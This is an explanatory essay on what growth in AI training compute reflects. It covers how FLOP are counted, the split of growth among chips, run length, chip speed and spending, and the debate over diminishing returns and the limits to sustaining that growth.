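# Whether growth in AI training compute reflects better algorithms, more hardware or waste, and how to tell

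## What is training compute, and what could its growth mean?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. For the leading language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Observers disagree about what this growth means. Some see it as the main cause of progress in AI, while others credit better training methods for most of the progress. Still others take the growth as a sign that improvements are getting harder to achieve, or that developers train models carelessly. The disagreement is partly about facts, but much of it comes from confusion over what training compute measures.

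### Counting the operations

A language model is a large formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion of them. Developers set the parameters in two stages, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes. In pre-training, software splits a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), feeds a stretch of it through the model and compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual one. A backward pass calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and the software adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. In post-training, developers tune the model to follow instructions and improve at particular skills such as coding.

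Training compute is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. The similar-looking FLOP/s measures a chip's speed in operations per second.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the estimate that most people still use. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP. The backward pass takes about twice as much again, which brings the total to 6N per token. For D training tokens:

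C ≈ 6 × N × D

Llama 3 405B has N = 4.05 × 10¹¹ parameters, and Meta trained it on D = 1.56 × 10¹³ tokens. The formula 6ND gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the figure Meta reports.

The formula leaves out some operations, mainly those that relate the tokens in a passage to one another. Kaplan and colleagues omitted them because they are a small share of the total in a large model that handles fairly short passages. Models known as mixtures of experts send each token through only part of the network, so for them N should count only the parameters active for a given token. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, still calls 6ND, with that adjustment, the standard approximation. Its table of open models shows why parameter counts alone are misleading. Llama 3 405B has about fifty times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B but took only about 22 times as much compute to train,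 because Qwen3-8B's developers trained it on more tokens (36 trillion).

If a developer does not publish N and D, one can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the length of the run, the peak speed of a chip and the utilization, which is the share of that peak speed used for the arithmetic the model needs. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps a public database of more than 3,000 AI models, says on its methods page, *Estimation*, that utilization is usually 30–50% for large runs. The page's worked example is ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model that took about 2,500 chip-days to train on chips with a peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At 30% utilization and 86,400 seconds a day, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

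Some developers disclose neither kind of detail. For their models, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores, using S-shaped curves fitted to the scores of models whose compute is known. According to Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, such estimates miss by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. They cannot show how far compute explains performance, because they already assume that compute predicts it, and Epoch AI recommends leaving them out of any such analysis. Of the 33 models that Epoch AI listed above 10²⁵ FLOP, it rated its compute estimate as high-precision for only nine.

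6ND covers only the final training run, which produces the released model. It leaves out experiments, abandoned runs and the time that chips sit idle. The usual figures also mostly describe pre-training, and Epoch AI records later fine-tuning in a separate column. Leaving out fine-tuning made little difference in 2020 but matters more now. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), improvements increasingly come from post-training techniques, including ones that let a model use more computing power when it answers, although more pre-training compute still helps.

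### What more compute buys

Developers spend on compute because the return has been fairly predictable. The standard measure of a language model's error is its loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that loss falls as a power of compute. Such a fitted formula is called a scaling law. In its simplest form:

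L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as how the text is cut into tokens. The exponent determines how quickly the loss falls as compute grows, and it is small. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, an 11% reduction. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

The fit assumes that the developer picks the best model size for each budget and has enough data. It also cannot hold forever, because text is partly unpredictable, so no model can bring the loss to zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, therefore adds a constant floor to the formula. It treats the result as a local empirical model whose slopes differ between experimental settings. A given cut in loss also does not produce a fixed gain on an exam or a coding test, where scores typically stay low for a while,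 climb and then level off.

Under this law, reducing loss by a constant percentage each year requires compute to grow by a constant factor each year. Fivefold growth in compute reduces loss by about 8%. Returns have diminished in this way from the start, so exponential growth in compute is not by itself a sign of a recent problem.

### The growth record

The trend became widely known through OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a blog post reporting that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. (The original text, quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, gave 3.5 months.) That is growth by a factor of roughly ten a year, and more than 300,000 over the whole period. Doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law for computer chips, would have given a factor of 7. OpenAI counted operations where it could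 and otherwise estimated compute from chip time, aiming to be right within a factor of two or three. It could use both methods for AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier at the start of the series, and got 4.7 × 10¹⁷ and 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

The series ended with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, programs that learned board games by playing against themselves. When Epoch AI re-examined the trend in 2024 with far more models, it excluded AlphaGo Zero and a related program, AlphaGo Master, because most of their compute had gone into simulating games to generate data, and these two alone were enough to distort the curve. Even without them, growth in the training compute of frontier models slowed around 2018, to about 4.2 times a year. Training compute for language models started lower and grew faster until about 2020, when the largest language models caught up with the largest AI systems of any kind.

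Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, reports that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That is a doubling every 5.2 months, and growth by a factor of about 10,000 over the whole period.

| Estimate | Models covered | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Selected well-known results | From 2012 | about 10× |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× |
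| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest at any time | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× (3.1–7.3) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5× (4–6) |

The ranges in brackets are 90% confidence intervals, and the one in the last row comes from Epoch AI's summary of its findings. Small differences in annual growth compound. Over five years, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by about 1,000, and sixfold growth multiplies it by nearly 8,000. A rough check against individual models supports the trend. GPT-3, from May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Growth of four to five times a year from there gives 1–3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and Epoch AI separately estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

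### Two questions that people run together

Growth in training compute and improvement in models have different causes. Compute grows through more chips, faster chips and longer training runs, all of which take money. Models improve through compute, algorithms and data. Someone who says that "algorithms drove the growth" in compute has usually confused the causes of better performance with the causes of more compute.

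A better algorithm, on its own, lets developers reach the same performance with less training compute. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* reports that the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, beat an earlier design at translating English into French with 61 times less training compute.

Better algorithms can raise total compute indirectly in two ways. First, they can let developers use more compute. In OpenAI's account of 2014 to 2016, splitting a training run over more chips soon stopped helping, so larger runs had little value. Later methods, such as processing far larger batches of examples at each step, raised that limit by keeping many more chips busy. Second, better algorithms can make more compute worth buying. If one FLOP now achieves what five did before, a run that would never have paid for itself may become attractive. But it may not, and the developer may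 just keep the savings, so algorithmic progress alone doesn't determine whether total compute rises.

### Putting algorithms and compute on one scale

Compute is the usual unit for comparing a better algorithm with a bigger computer. The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same performance.

Suppose an old training recipe needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain loss, and a new one needs 2 × 10²⁴. The compute-equivalent gain is 5. Now suppose the developer uses 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train with the new recipe. Effective compute, the amount the old recipe would have needed to do as well, is training compute multiplied by the gain, or 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Compared with the original run, physical compute rose fourfold and effective compute twentyfold. Because the factors multiply, studies that attribute a share of the growth to each usually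 use logarithms, which here gives 46% to compute and 54% to the recipe.

Hernandez and Brown made an early calculation of this sort in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They estimated that effective compute for the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. They attributed a factor of 300,000 to physical compute and a factor of 25 to better algorithms, so physical compute accounts for about 80% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. However, the factor of 25 matches their measurement for image classifiers, and they thought it unclear how well such gains carry over to other tasks.

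That doubt applies to the whole method, because the size of a compute-equivalent gain depends on the test used to measure it. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated gains for techniques that developers apply after pre-training. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model tuned on human examples and preferences, they found a gain of more than 3,900-fold at following instructions and none on many other language tests.

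The gain from a better algorithm can also depend on scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the gain as a function f(C): the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If f is constant, a single number describes the gain. If f rises with C, an improvement that saves little compute in a small experiment may save a great deal at the frontier, and effective compute is no longer a single well-defined quantity. *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges this but still uses the concept, partly because major AI companies use it in their planning.

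Finally, many studies estimate algorithmic progress without directly comparing two recipes. They measure how much performance improved, subtract the improvement expected from the growth in compute, and attribute the remainder to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth left over after accounting for measured inputs. The remainder also includes the effects of anything the studies didn't measure, such as better training data, and any error in the scaling law.

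### Three claims to test

"More hardware", "better algorithms" and "waste" are too vague to test until one says which question each is supposed to answer.

More hardware explains the growth in training compute almost by definition. The claim that it also explains better models is bold, because it implies that an old recipe, run with today's compute on data of the old quality, would get most of the way to today's performance. Researchers can check this by scaling up old recipes, or by extrapolating from small versions when the full run would cost too much.

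If better algorithms explain the gains in performance, the old recipe should need many times the compute of today's runs to match their results. Showing that algorithms also caused the growth in compute requires different evidence, either that older methods stopped improving with extra compute at some scale where newer ones continue to improve, or that developers approved larger runs because efficiency had improved.

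Waste could mean two things. Returns to compute may have fallen, in which case new models should do worse than scaling laws fitted to earlier models would predict. OpenAI remarked in 2018 that massive compute "sometimes just exposes the shortcomings of our current algorithms." Or developers may have trained carelessly, using much more compute than they needed to get the same result with the methods and data available at the time. If someone matches a 2024 model in 2026 with a tenth of the compute, that shows waste in 2024 only if the methods and data needed to save that compute already existed then.

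## Where does the extra compute come from?

Most of it comes from developers using more chips and running them for longer. Faster chips account for only about a quarter of the growth in frontier training compute since 2018. Researchers work out such shares by breaking training compute into four factors:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilization

A training run's compute is the product of four factors, so multiplying the growth in each gives the growth in compute. If a developer uses twice as many chips, each three times as fast, and the other two factors stay the same, compute grows sixfold. On a log scale, the extra chips account for log 2 / log 6, or 39%, of the growth, and the faster chips account for the other 61%.

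### Two Meta runs compared

Meta released OPT-175B, a language model the size of GPT-3, in May 2022 and Llama 3 405B in July 2024. Epoch AI puts the training compute of OPT-175B at 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and Llama 3 405B took 88 times as much. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) mentions that Meta trained its OPT models on a cluster of 128 servers. At the usual eight chips per server, that is 1,024 Nvidia A100s. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's newer H100s for Llama 3 405B, according to Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*. The peak speeds below are Epoch AI's figures for 16-bit arithmetic.

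| Factor | OPT-175B | Llama 3 405B | Ratio | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1,024 | 16,384 | 16 | 62% |
| Peak speed per chip (FLOP/s) | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 3.2 | 26% |
| Time × utilization (days at full speed) | 16 | 27 | 1.7 | 12% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.3 × 10²³ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 88 | 100% |

Dividing compute by the first two factors gives only the product of time and utilization, so the two share a row. At 40% utilization, the runs would have lasted 39 and 68 days. But utilization in either run could have been anywhere in the usual range of 30–50%. Training time nearly tripled if utilization fell from 50% to 30% between the two runs, and hardly changed if it rose from 30% to 50%.

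The choice of runs also matters, so estimating a trend takes many models. OPT-175B was not at the frontier when it came out. Google's PaLM, published a month earlier, had taken about six times as much compute, and Llama 3 405B took only 15 times as much as PaLM.

### The trend across frontier models

Epoch AI did the same calculation for frontier models since 2018, defined as those among the ten with the most training compute. It fitted an exponential trend to each factor and repeated the fits on 500 random resamplings of the models to see how much the results varied.

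| Factor | Growth per year | 10th–90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | about 40% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | about 33% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | about 27% |

The three growth rates multiply to 3.6, while training compute for these models grew 4.2-fold a year (3.7 to 4.6). Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data, since developers disclose the chip count for some models and the training time for others. Among models for which it had all three figures, the product grew 4.3-fold a year, close to the trend in compute. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Epoch AI had estimated compute for some models from their chips and training time.

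The table omits utilization because Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models. Among those models, utilization rose about 1.1-fold a year (90% interval 1.0 to 1.2), which would account for 7% of the growth in compute (0% to 12%). Utilization may therefore not have improved at all. Poor utilization can't explain rising compute, because it reduces the number of useful operations a cluster performs. The section on waste covers its cost.

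All three factors matter, but their ranking is less certain. When Epoch AI looked only at the top five models at any time, the share of compute growth that came from using more chips rose to 48%. When it started the series in 2017 instead of 2018, the estimated growth in chip speed rose from 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold a year, probably because the earlier start includes more models trained before chips had special circuits for AI arithmetic.

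### Longer runs, and why they may stop getting longer

A separate Epoch AI analysis covers 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest at release. Their training time grew about 1.4-fold a year (1.3 to 1.5). Epoch AI still attributes about a third of compute growth since 2018 to longer runs, but their share looks smaller in the more recent data. Language-model compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and a 1.4-fold increase in training time accounts for only 21% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. The remaining 3.6-fold annual growth has to come from more chips, faster chips and perhaps better utilization.

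This source of growth has a limit, which Sevilla and colleagues worked out with a simple model. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a fixed deadline. Starting earlier gives the chips more time to work, but it also means buying older chips and committing to an older training recipe. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L yields effective compute in proportion to

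L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's updated inputs assume that chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold. That makes g = ln 1.35 + ln 3 = 1.40, so the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On current trends, the longest runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

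Most of the pressure towards shorter training runs comes from algorithmic progress, because a long run locks in algorithms that will soon be out of date. If better chips were the only reason to wait, the same formula would allow runs of more than three years. This pressure is one way that algorithmic progress holds down training compute.

The limit is also soft. Under the formula, a 12-month run gets 94% as much effective compute as an 8.6-month run for the same budget, and an 18-month run gets 70%. The model's assumptions are rough too. New chips arrive in generations a year or more apart, so delaying a run by two months often brings no better hardware. The model also counts the full price of the chips against a single run, although the owner can reuse them. Reuse favors shorter runs on more chips, as does renting, which Sevilla and colleagues discuss but don't model in depth. A developer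 can add new chips partway through a run, and Epoch AI's update assumes that this removes the incentive to wait for a bigger budget.

If training time stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in compute would slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several of them. But Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the compute used in the largest runs keeps growing faster than that, those runs will need a growing share of the world's new chips.

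### Faster chips and cruder numbers

Part of the gain in chip speed comes from calculating with less precise numbers. A chip can store a number in 32 bits, which gives about seven significant digits, or in 16 bits, which gives two or three. Shorter numbers take less circuitry to multiply and less time to move. As a rule of thumb, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

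Chip designers added circuits called tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once and work fastest with short formats. An H100's peak speed is 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about 15 times as fast, in 16-bit arithmetic on its tensor cores. Across many chips, Epoch AI found an average speedup of about 11 times. It credits tensor cores and their short formats with roughly half of the improvement in chip performance since they appeared. The rest comes from ordinary chip improvements. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman holds the format fixed at 16 bits and finds growth of 36% a year, mainly from more transistors, better manufacturing and designs specialized for AI.

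A 16-bit multiplication and a 32-bit one each count as one FLOP, so some of the recorded growth in compute comes from a switch to less precise operations. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes an eightfold gain over ten years, or about 23% a year, to lower precision. This gain is usually counted as hardware progress, but it also depended on developers learning to keep training stable at lower precision.

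The gain from lower-precision training will be hard to repeat. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) identified the training format of 272 notable models and found that each of the two main 16-bit formats took about three years to reach half of new models. If 8-bit training follows the same pattern, it could become standard by about 2028. The switch would double chip speed once, which equals about five months of growth at today's rate. Four-bit training might follow if developers can keep it stable, but there is little or no room to go below four bits.

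### Better chips or more money?

Peak speed per chip overstates what hardware progress contributes, because faster chips also cost more. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the performance of its 2016 chip, the P100, at 5.5 times the price after inflation. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold. To separate better chips from bigger budgets, it helps to use a different identity:

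training compute = training cost × compute per dollar

Training cost here usually means the cost of the final training run. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues count energy plus an amortized share of the hardware cost, covering only the part of the chips' working life that the run uses. More chips, longer runs and more expensive chips all raise this cost. The two identities divide the same growth in different ways, so their shares can't be added together.

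Chip performance per dollar has grown about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI calculated this from quarterly sales of 24 kinds of chip through the end of 2025, weighting each by the money spent on it. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then nearly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The measure uses peak speeds from specification sheets and adjusts for the number of bits, so it excludes speed gained only by using shorter numbers. A developer who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training therefore gains more speed per dollar than the 49% figure suggests.

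Epoch AI's headline figure is that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold annual growth in computation per dollar gives 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending therefore accounts for about three quarters of the growth and cheaper computation for about one quarter.

Older data suggest a larger role for hardware. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of frontier training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Compute has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so spending would account for about 60% of that growth, with a range of half to four fifths. The periods don't match exactly, but hardware plausibly contributed more in those years because developers were moving to tensor cores and 16-bit training.

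The two Meta runs show how much the choice of identity matters. An H100 is 3.2 times as fast as an A100, but at Epoch AI's prices it delivers only about 1.4 times as much performance per dollar. Meta's later cluster had 51 times the peak speed of the earlier one, and its chips would have cost about 36 times as much. Faster chips accounted for 26% of the growth in compute between the runs, while cheaper computation accounted for only about 8% if utilization was the same in both.

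Company spending on compute is consistent with this, although it also covers experiments and serving users. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both far faster than chips are getting cheaper. Better hardware, then, explains roughly a quarter of the recent growth in training compute, and perhaps 40% in the years when 16-bit training was spreading. The rest comes from developers spending more money on larger clusters and longer training runs.

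## Does rising compute mean that returns are falling?

If developers have to spend 3.5 times as much on training each year to keep AI improving, compute may be giving a poor return on that money. Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, made a version of this argument in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* (2018, revised 2019), soon after OpenAI's *AI and compute* had drawn attention to how fast training compute was growing. He argued that OpenAI's figures, which many readers took as a sign that very capable AI was close, could just as easily be a sign that it was further off.

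### Garfinkel's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Compute had grown much faster than people had thought.
2. Progress in AI had been whatever people had already observed. OpenAI's figures gave no new information about what AI systems could do.
3. So each increase in compute had bought less progress than people had thought.
4. Growth that fast is also harder to keep up, so people had overestimated how long it would last.

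If compute is one of the main drivers of AI progress, that progress should slow fairly soon, and AI will be less advanced at that point than people had hoped.

Garfinkel regarded falling returns as roughly the default interpretation of rising compute, because people interpret rising inputs that way in other fields. The pharmaceutical industry worries about "Eroom's law" (Moore's law with the name spelled backwards), the observation that drug development has been steady despite exponentially growing research budgets and much better tools. Garfinkel also cited a 2018 paper by Bloom and colleagues, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which reaches similarly pessimistic conclusions about agriculture and semiconductor manufacturing. Garfinkel thought anyone who wanted to treat AI differently needed a clear reason.

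But semiconductor chips improved enormously for decades while the research effort behind them grew. Progress can therefore continue for a long time even as research productivity falls, provided that someone keeps paying for the growing effort.

### The argument in symbols

A simple formula shows what the argument implies:

progress per year = b × (doublings of compute + doublings of algorithmic efficiency)

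Suppose we measure AI progress in points on a capability index, and let b be the number of points gained from each doubling of effective compute. If AI improves by 10 points a year, and an observer believes that compute and algorithmic efficiency each double once a year, then b = 10 / (1 + 1) = 5. If the observer then learns that compute actually doubled three times a year, the estimate becomes b = 10 / (3 + 1) = 2.5, so each doubling yields half as much progress as the observer thought.

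The observer could instead conclude that algorithms had improved less than expected. This would only weaken the result, because b would be 10 / 3, or 3.3, even with no algorithmic progress.

The table gives the progress to expect in a future year, assuming that algorithmic efficiency still doubles once.

| Doublings of compute that year | Points if b = 5 | Points if b = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 10 |
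| 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

Someone who learns of the three doublings but keeps the old value of b will forecast 20 points a year, which is the mistake Garfinkel warned about. The corrected value gives 10 points, the same forecast as before OpenAI's figures came out. The new figures and the corrected b together change that original forecast only if compute growth slows, which is why the argument depends heavily on its fourth step.

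### Low returns, falling returns and waste

Garfinkel's argument implies that b was lower than people thought. It doesn't show that b was falling, which would require comparing two periods, or that anyone wasted compute.

Returns per FLOP do fall under a scaling law, even when b is constant. With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found, each doubling of compute cuts a model's loss by about 3.4%, but takes twice as much additional compute as the last. The philosopher Toby Ord emphasizes this in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), which says the scaling laws demonstrate "poor but predictable scaling." GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each clearly better than the model before, but each took about 70 times as much compute. Ord argues that in most other fields, people would see a need for such increases as proof that things were going badly. The usual kind of algorithmic progress lowers the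 compute needed for each level of quality, but doesn't reduce the factor by which compute must grow to get from one level to the next.

Low returns are not evidence of waste, because even a developer who uses the best known methods gets only 3.4% per doubling of compute. Waste is a separate question. When Peng (2018) collected reactions to OpenAI's chart for the news site Synced, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, said that "techies love playing with bigger toys" and that the chart showed only that researchers had more resources available. If Howard was right, researchers could have got the same results with less compute.

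Predictable but diminishing returns do put pressure on developers to become more efficient. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, works out how much, for a developer with a constant yearly supply of physical resources such as electricity. Lu's formula for the excess loss (the part above the floor) after t years, relative to its starting value, is

X(t) = (1 + (2^(βt) − 1) / (β ln 2))^(−κ)

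Here β is the number of times efficiency doubles each year, and κ, the scaling exponent, is 0.063 in Lu's illustration. Over ten years, excess loss falls by 14% with no efficiency gains, by 25% if efficiency doubles every two years, and by 31% if it doubles every 16 months. Lu's efficiency term covers both hardware and algorithms, so these figures don't separate their effects.

### Can a small gain be worth a lot?

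A small reduction in error may let a model do much longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes this point with a simple calculation. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, then the longest task it can finish half the time has

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

steps. At 90% accuracy per step, H is about 7. At 99% it is 69, and at 99.9% it is 693. The last improvement would add less than one percentage point to a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. The formula assumes that every step is equally hard and that the model never notices and repairs a mistake, so the exact numbers don't carry over to real work.

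This is a good answer to Ord's worry, and Ord gives a similar one, that the financial value of AI may rise much faster than technical measures of its quality. But it doesn't answer Garfinkel's argument. Someone who has observed a given amount of progress, however it is measured, and then learns that compute grew faster than expected should still lower their estimate of the return per doubling of compute.

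### Two replies to Garfinkel

A 2019 forum post, *On AI and Compute*, questions the second step, that progress was as observed. It starts from the equation Capability = Compute × Algorithms, which becomes the sum in the formula above when you take logarithms. If compute turns out to be higher than expected, then either algorithms are worse than people thought or capability is better. Garfinkel in effect concluded that algorithms were worse. The post replies that estimates of capability could be revised upward somewhat, because nobody can measure it precisely.

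In the worked example, though, keeping b at 5 would mean that AI had improved by 20 points a year while observers saw 10. That is a lot to miss, and even the post's default is to lower the estimate for algorithms.

The post relies more on the idea that AI might reach human level once it has a suitable algorithm and about as much compute as a human brain. If so, the rate of return so far matters less than when compute reaches that threshold, and faster growth brings that date forward. In the comments, a reader asked whether the author would accept Garfinkel's point given a trustworthy measure of how far AI capability was from human level. The author said yes, as long as people had roughly known the state of AI and its rate of progress beforehand. So learning that compute grew quickly should make people more pessimistic if they forecast by extrapolating observed progress, but not if they forecast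 from a compute threshold.

Garfinkel had also considered the threshold argument, and thought that anyone making it must estimate the required compute without relying on the current rate of return, show that this much compute will be available before growth stops, and show that having it would be nearly enough to build broadly capable systems. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could do all three convincingly.

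### How long could the growth last?

For the claim that growth was unsustainable, Garfinkel relied on Ryan Carey, also at the Future of Humanity Institute. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, took the compute of the largest experiments to be growing about tenfold a year, while the price of computation fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment would then rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (There is a slip in the algebra, and the range should be 1.05 to 1.3, but this hardly affects the conclusions.)

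Carey started from AlphaGo Zero, which cost about $10 million including preliminary runs, and asked when costs would hit a ceiling. He estimated that the trend would reach a private company's ceiling of $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, in 3.5 to 4.5 years. It would take five to six years to reach the US government's ceiling of $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, which is about the share spent on the Manhattan Project. Specialized chips that made computation a thousand times cheaper might add another three or four years. The trend therefore had to end between about 2022 and 2028, though Carey stressed that it could end sooner.

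The trend of tenfold growth a year ended almost at once. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a 2021 forum post, found that the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Including AlphaGo Zero exaggerates the contrast, but growth slowed even without it. If the trend had continued from AlphaGo Zero, the largest run in July 2025 would have taken about 10³¹ FLOP. Grok 4, released that month, took about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 20,000 times less.

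Carey's ceilings can't explain this, because costs were far below them. The 2021 post put the cost of GPT-3 at $5–12 million. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that experiments before 2018 were small compared with the computing power available, so researchers could scale up quickly on existing machines. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build.

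The slower trend that followed, at four to five times a year, has lasted much longer. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which draws on Epoch AI's database through July 2026, reports that the most expensive known training run still costs only hundreds of millions of dollars. Starting from a round $500 million and growing 3.5-fold a year, the cost would pass Carey's private ceiling in about three years and the government ceiling in about five. Carey's 2018 estimates of the time left before each ceiling were not much longer.

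Carey's limit on private spending for a single experiment may have been too low, however. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023. This covers research and serving customers as well as training, so it isn't directly comparable with Carey's limit. But Carey based that limit on the research budgets of the largest technology companies, and Anthropic, a much smaller company, now spends about twice as much on compute alone.

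A newer version of the sustainability argument concerns the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples, they will have about 80% within five years. From then on they can grow only as fast as total supply. To keep up fourfold growth, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centers every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. It doesn't expect progress to stop, since even a constant budget would add chips each year, and the chips would keep improving.

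Growth in training compute may already be slowing. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although fivefold growth a year would have produced one about six times as large by then. Either the largest runs are growing more slowly or developers have kept larger ones secret. Epoch notes that it has had limited data on closed frontier models since early 2025.

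### Did crossing a threshold matter?

Carey's estimates also allow a rough check on the threshold argument. The median estimate of the computing power needed to simulate a human brain was 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Running that for an 18-year childhood takes about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4's training compute came close. *On AI and Compute* used a lower estimate of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which it rounded to 10²⁵ FLOP for the same 18 years. It correctly forecast a project of that size by 2024, as GPT-4 passed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023.

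Neither crossing shows up as a sudden change. On the capability index described below, Grok 4 scored 146.9, and OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.1 three months earlier. That isn't strong evidence against thresholds in general. Carey's milestone assumed a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's, and estimates of the brain's compute ranged from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. With a range that wide, a large training run in almost any year would have passed somebody's threshold, so Garfinkel's doubts about the argument look justified.

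### What happened to capability

GPT-3 provided early evidence against falling returns. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on the model, says that many people had expected such a large increase in size to bring diminishing or even negative returns, and that most were surprised when the benefits continued. The loss curve was flattening as the scaling law predicted, but the model kept gaining useful abilities.

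For recent years, the Epoch Capabilities Index provides a more systematic measure by combining scores from many benchmarks. Its method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on a single scale, so it can compare models that were not tested on the same benchmarks. The method requires no assumptions about how capability grows with time or training compute, so it avoids the circularity of estimating compute from benchmark scores.

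Epoch AI fitted separate straight lines to two kinds of record-setting models. One kind, reasoning models, first appeared in September 2024 and writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering.

| Record-setting models | First | Last | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning (10) | GPT-4, March 2023: 126.2 | GPT-4.5, February 2025: 137.6 | 6 |
| Reasoning (13) | o1-mini, September 2024: 136.6 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026: 162.5 | 14 |

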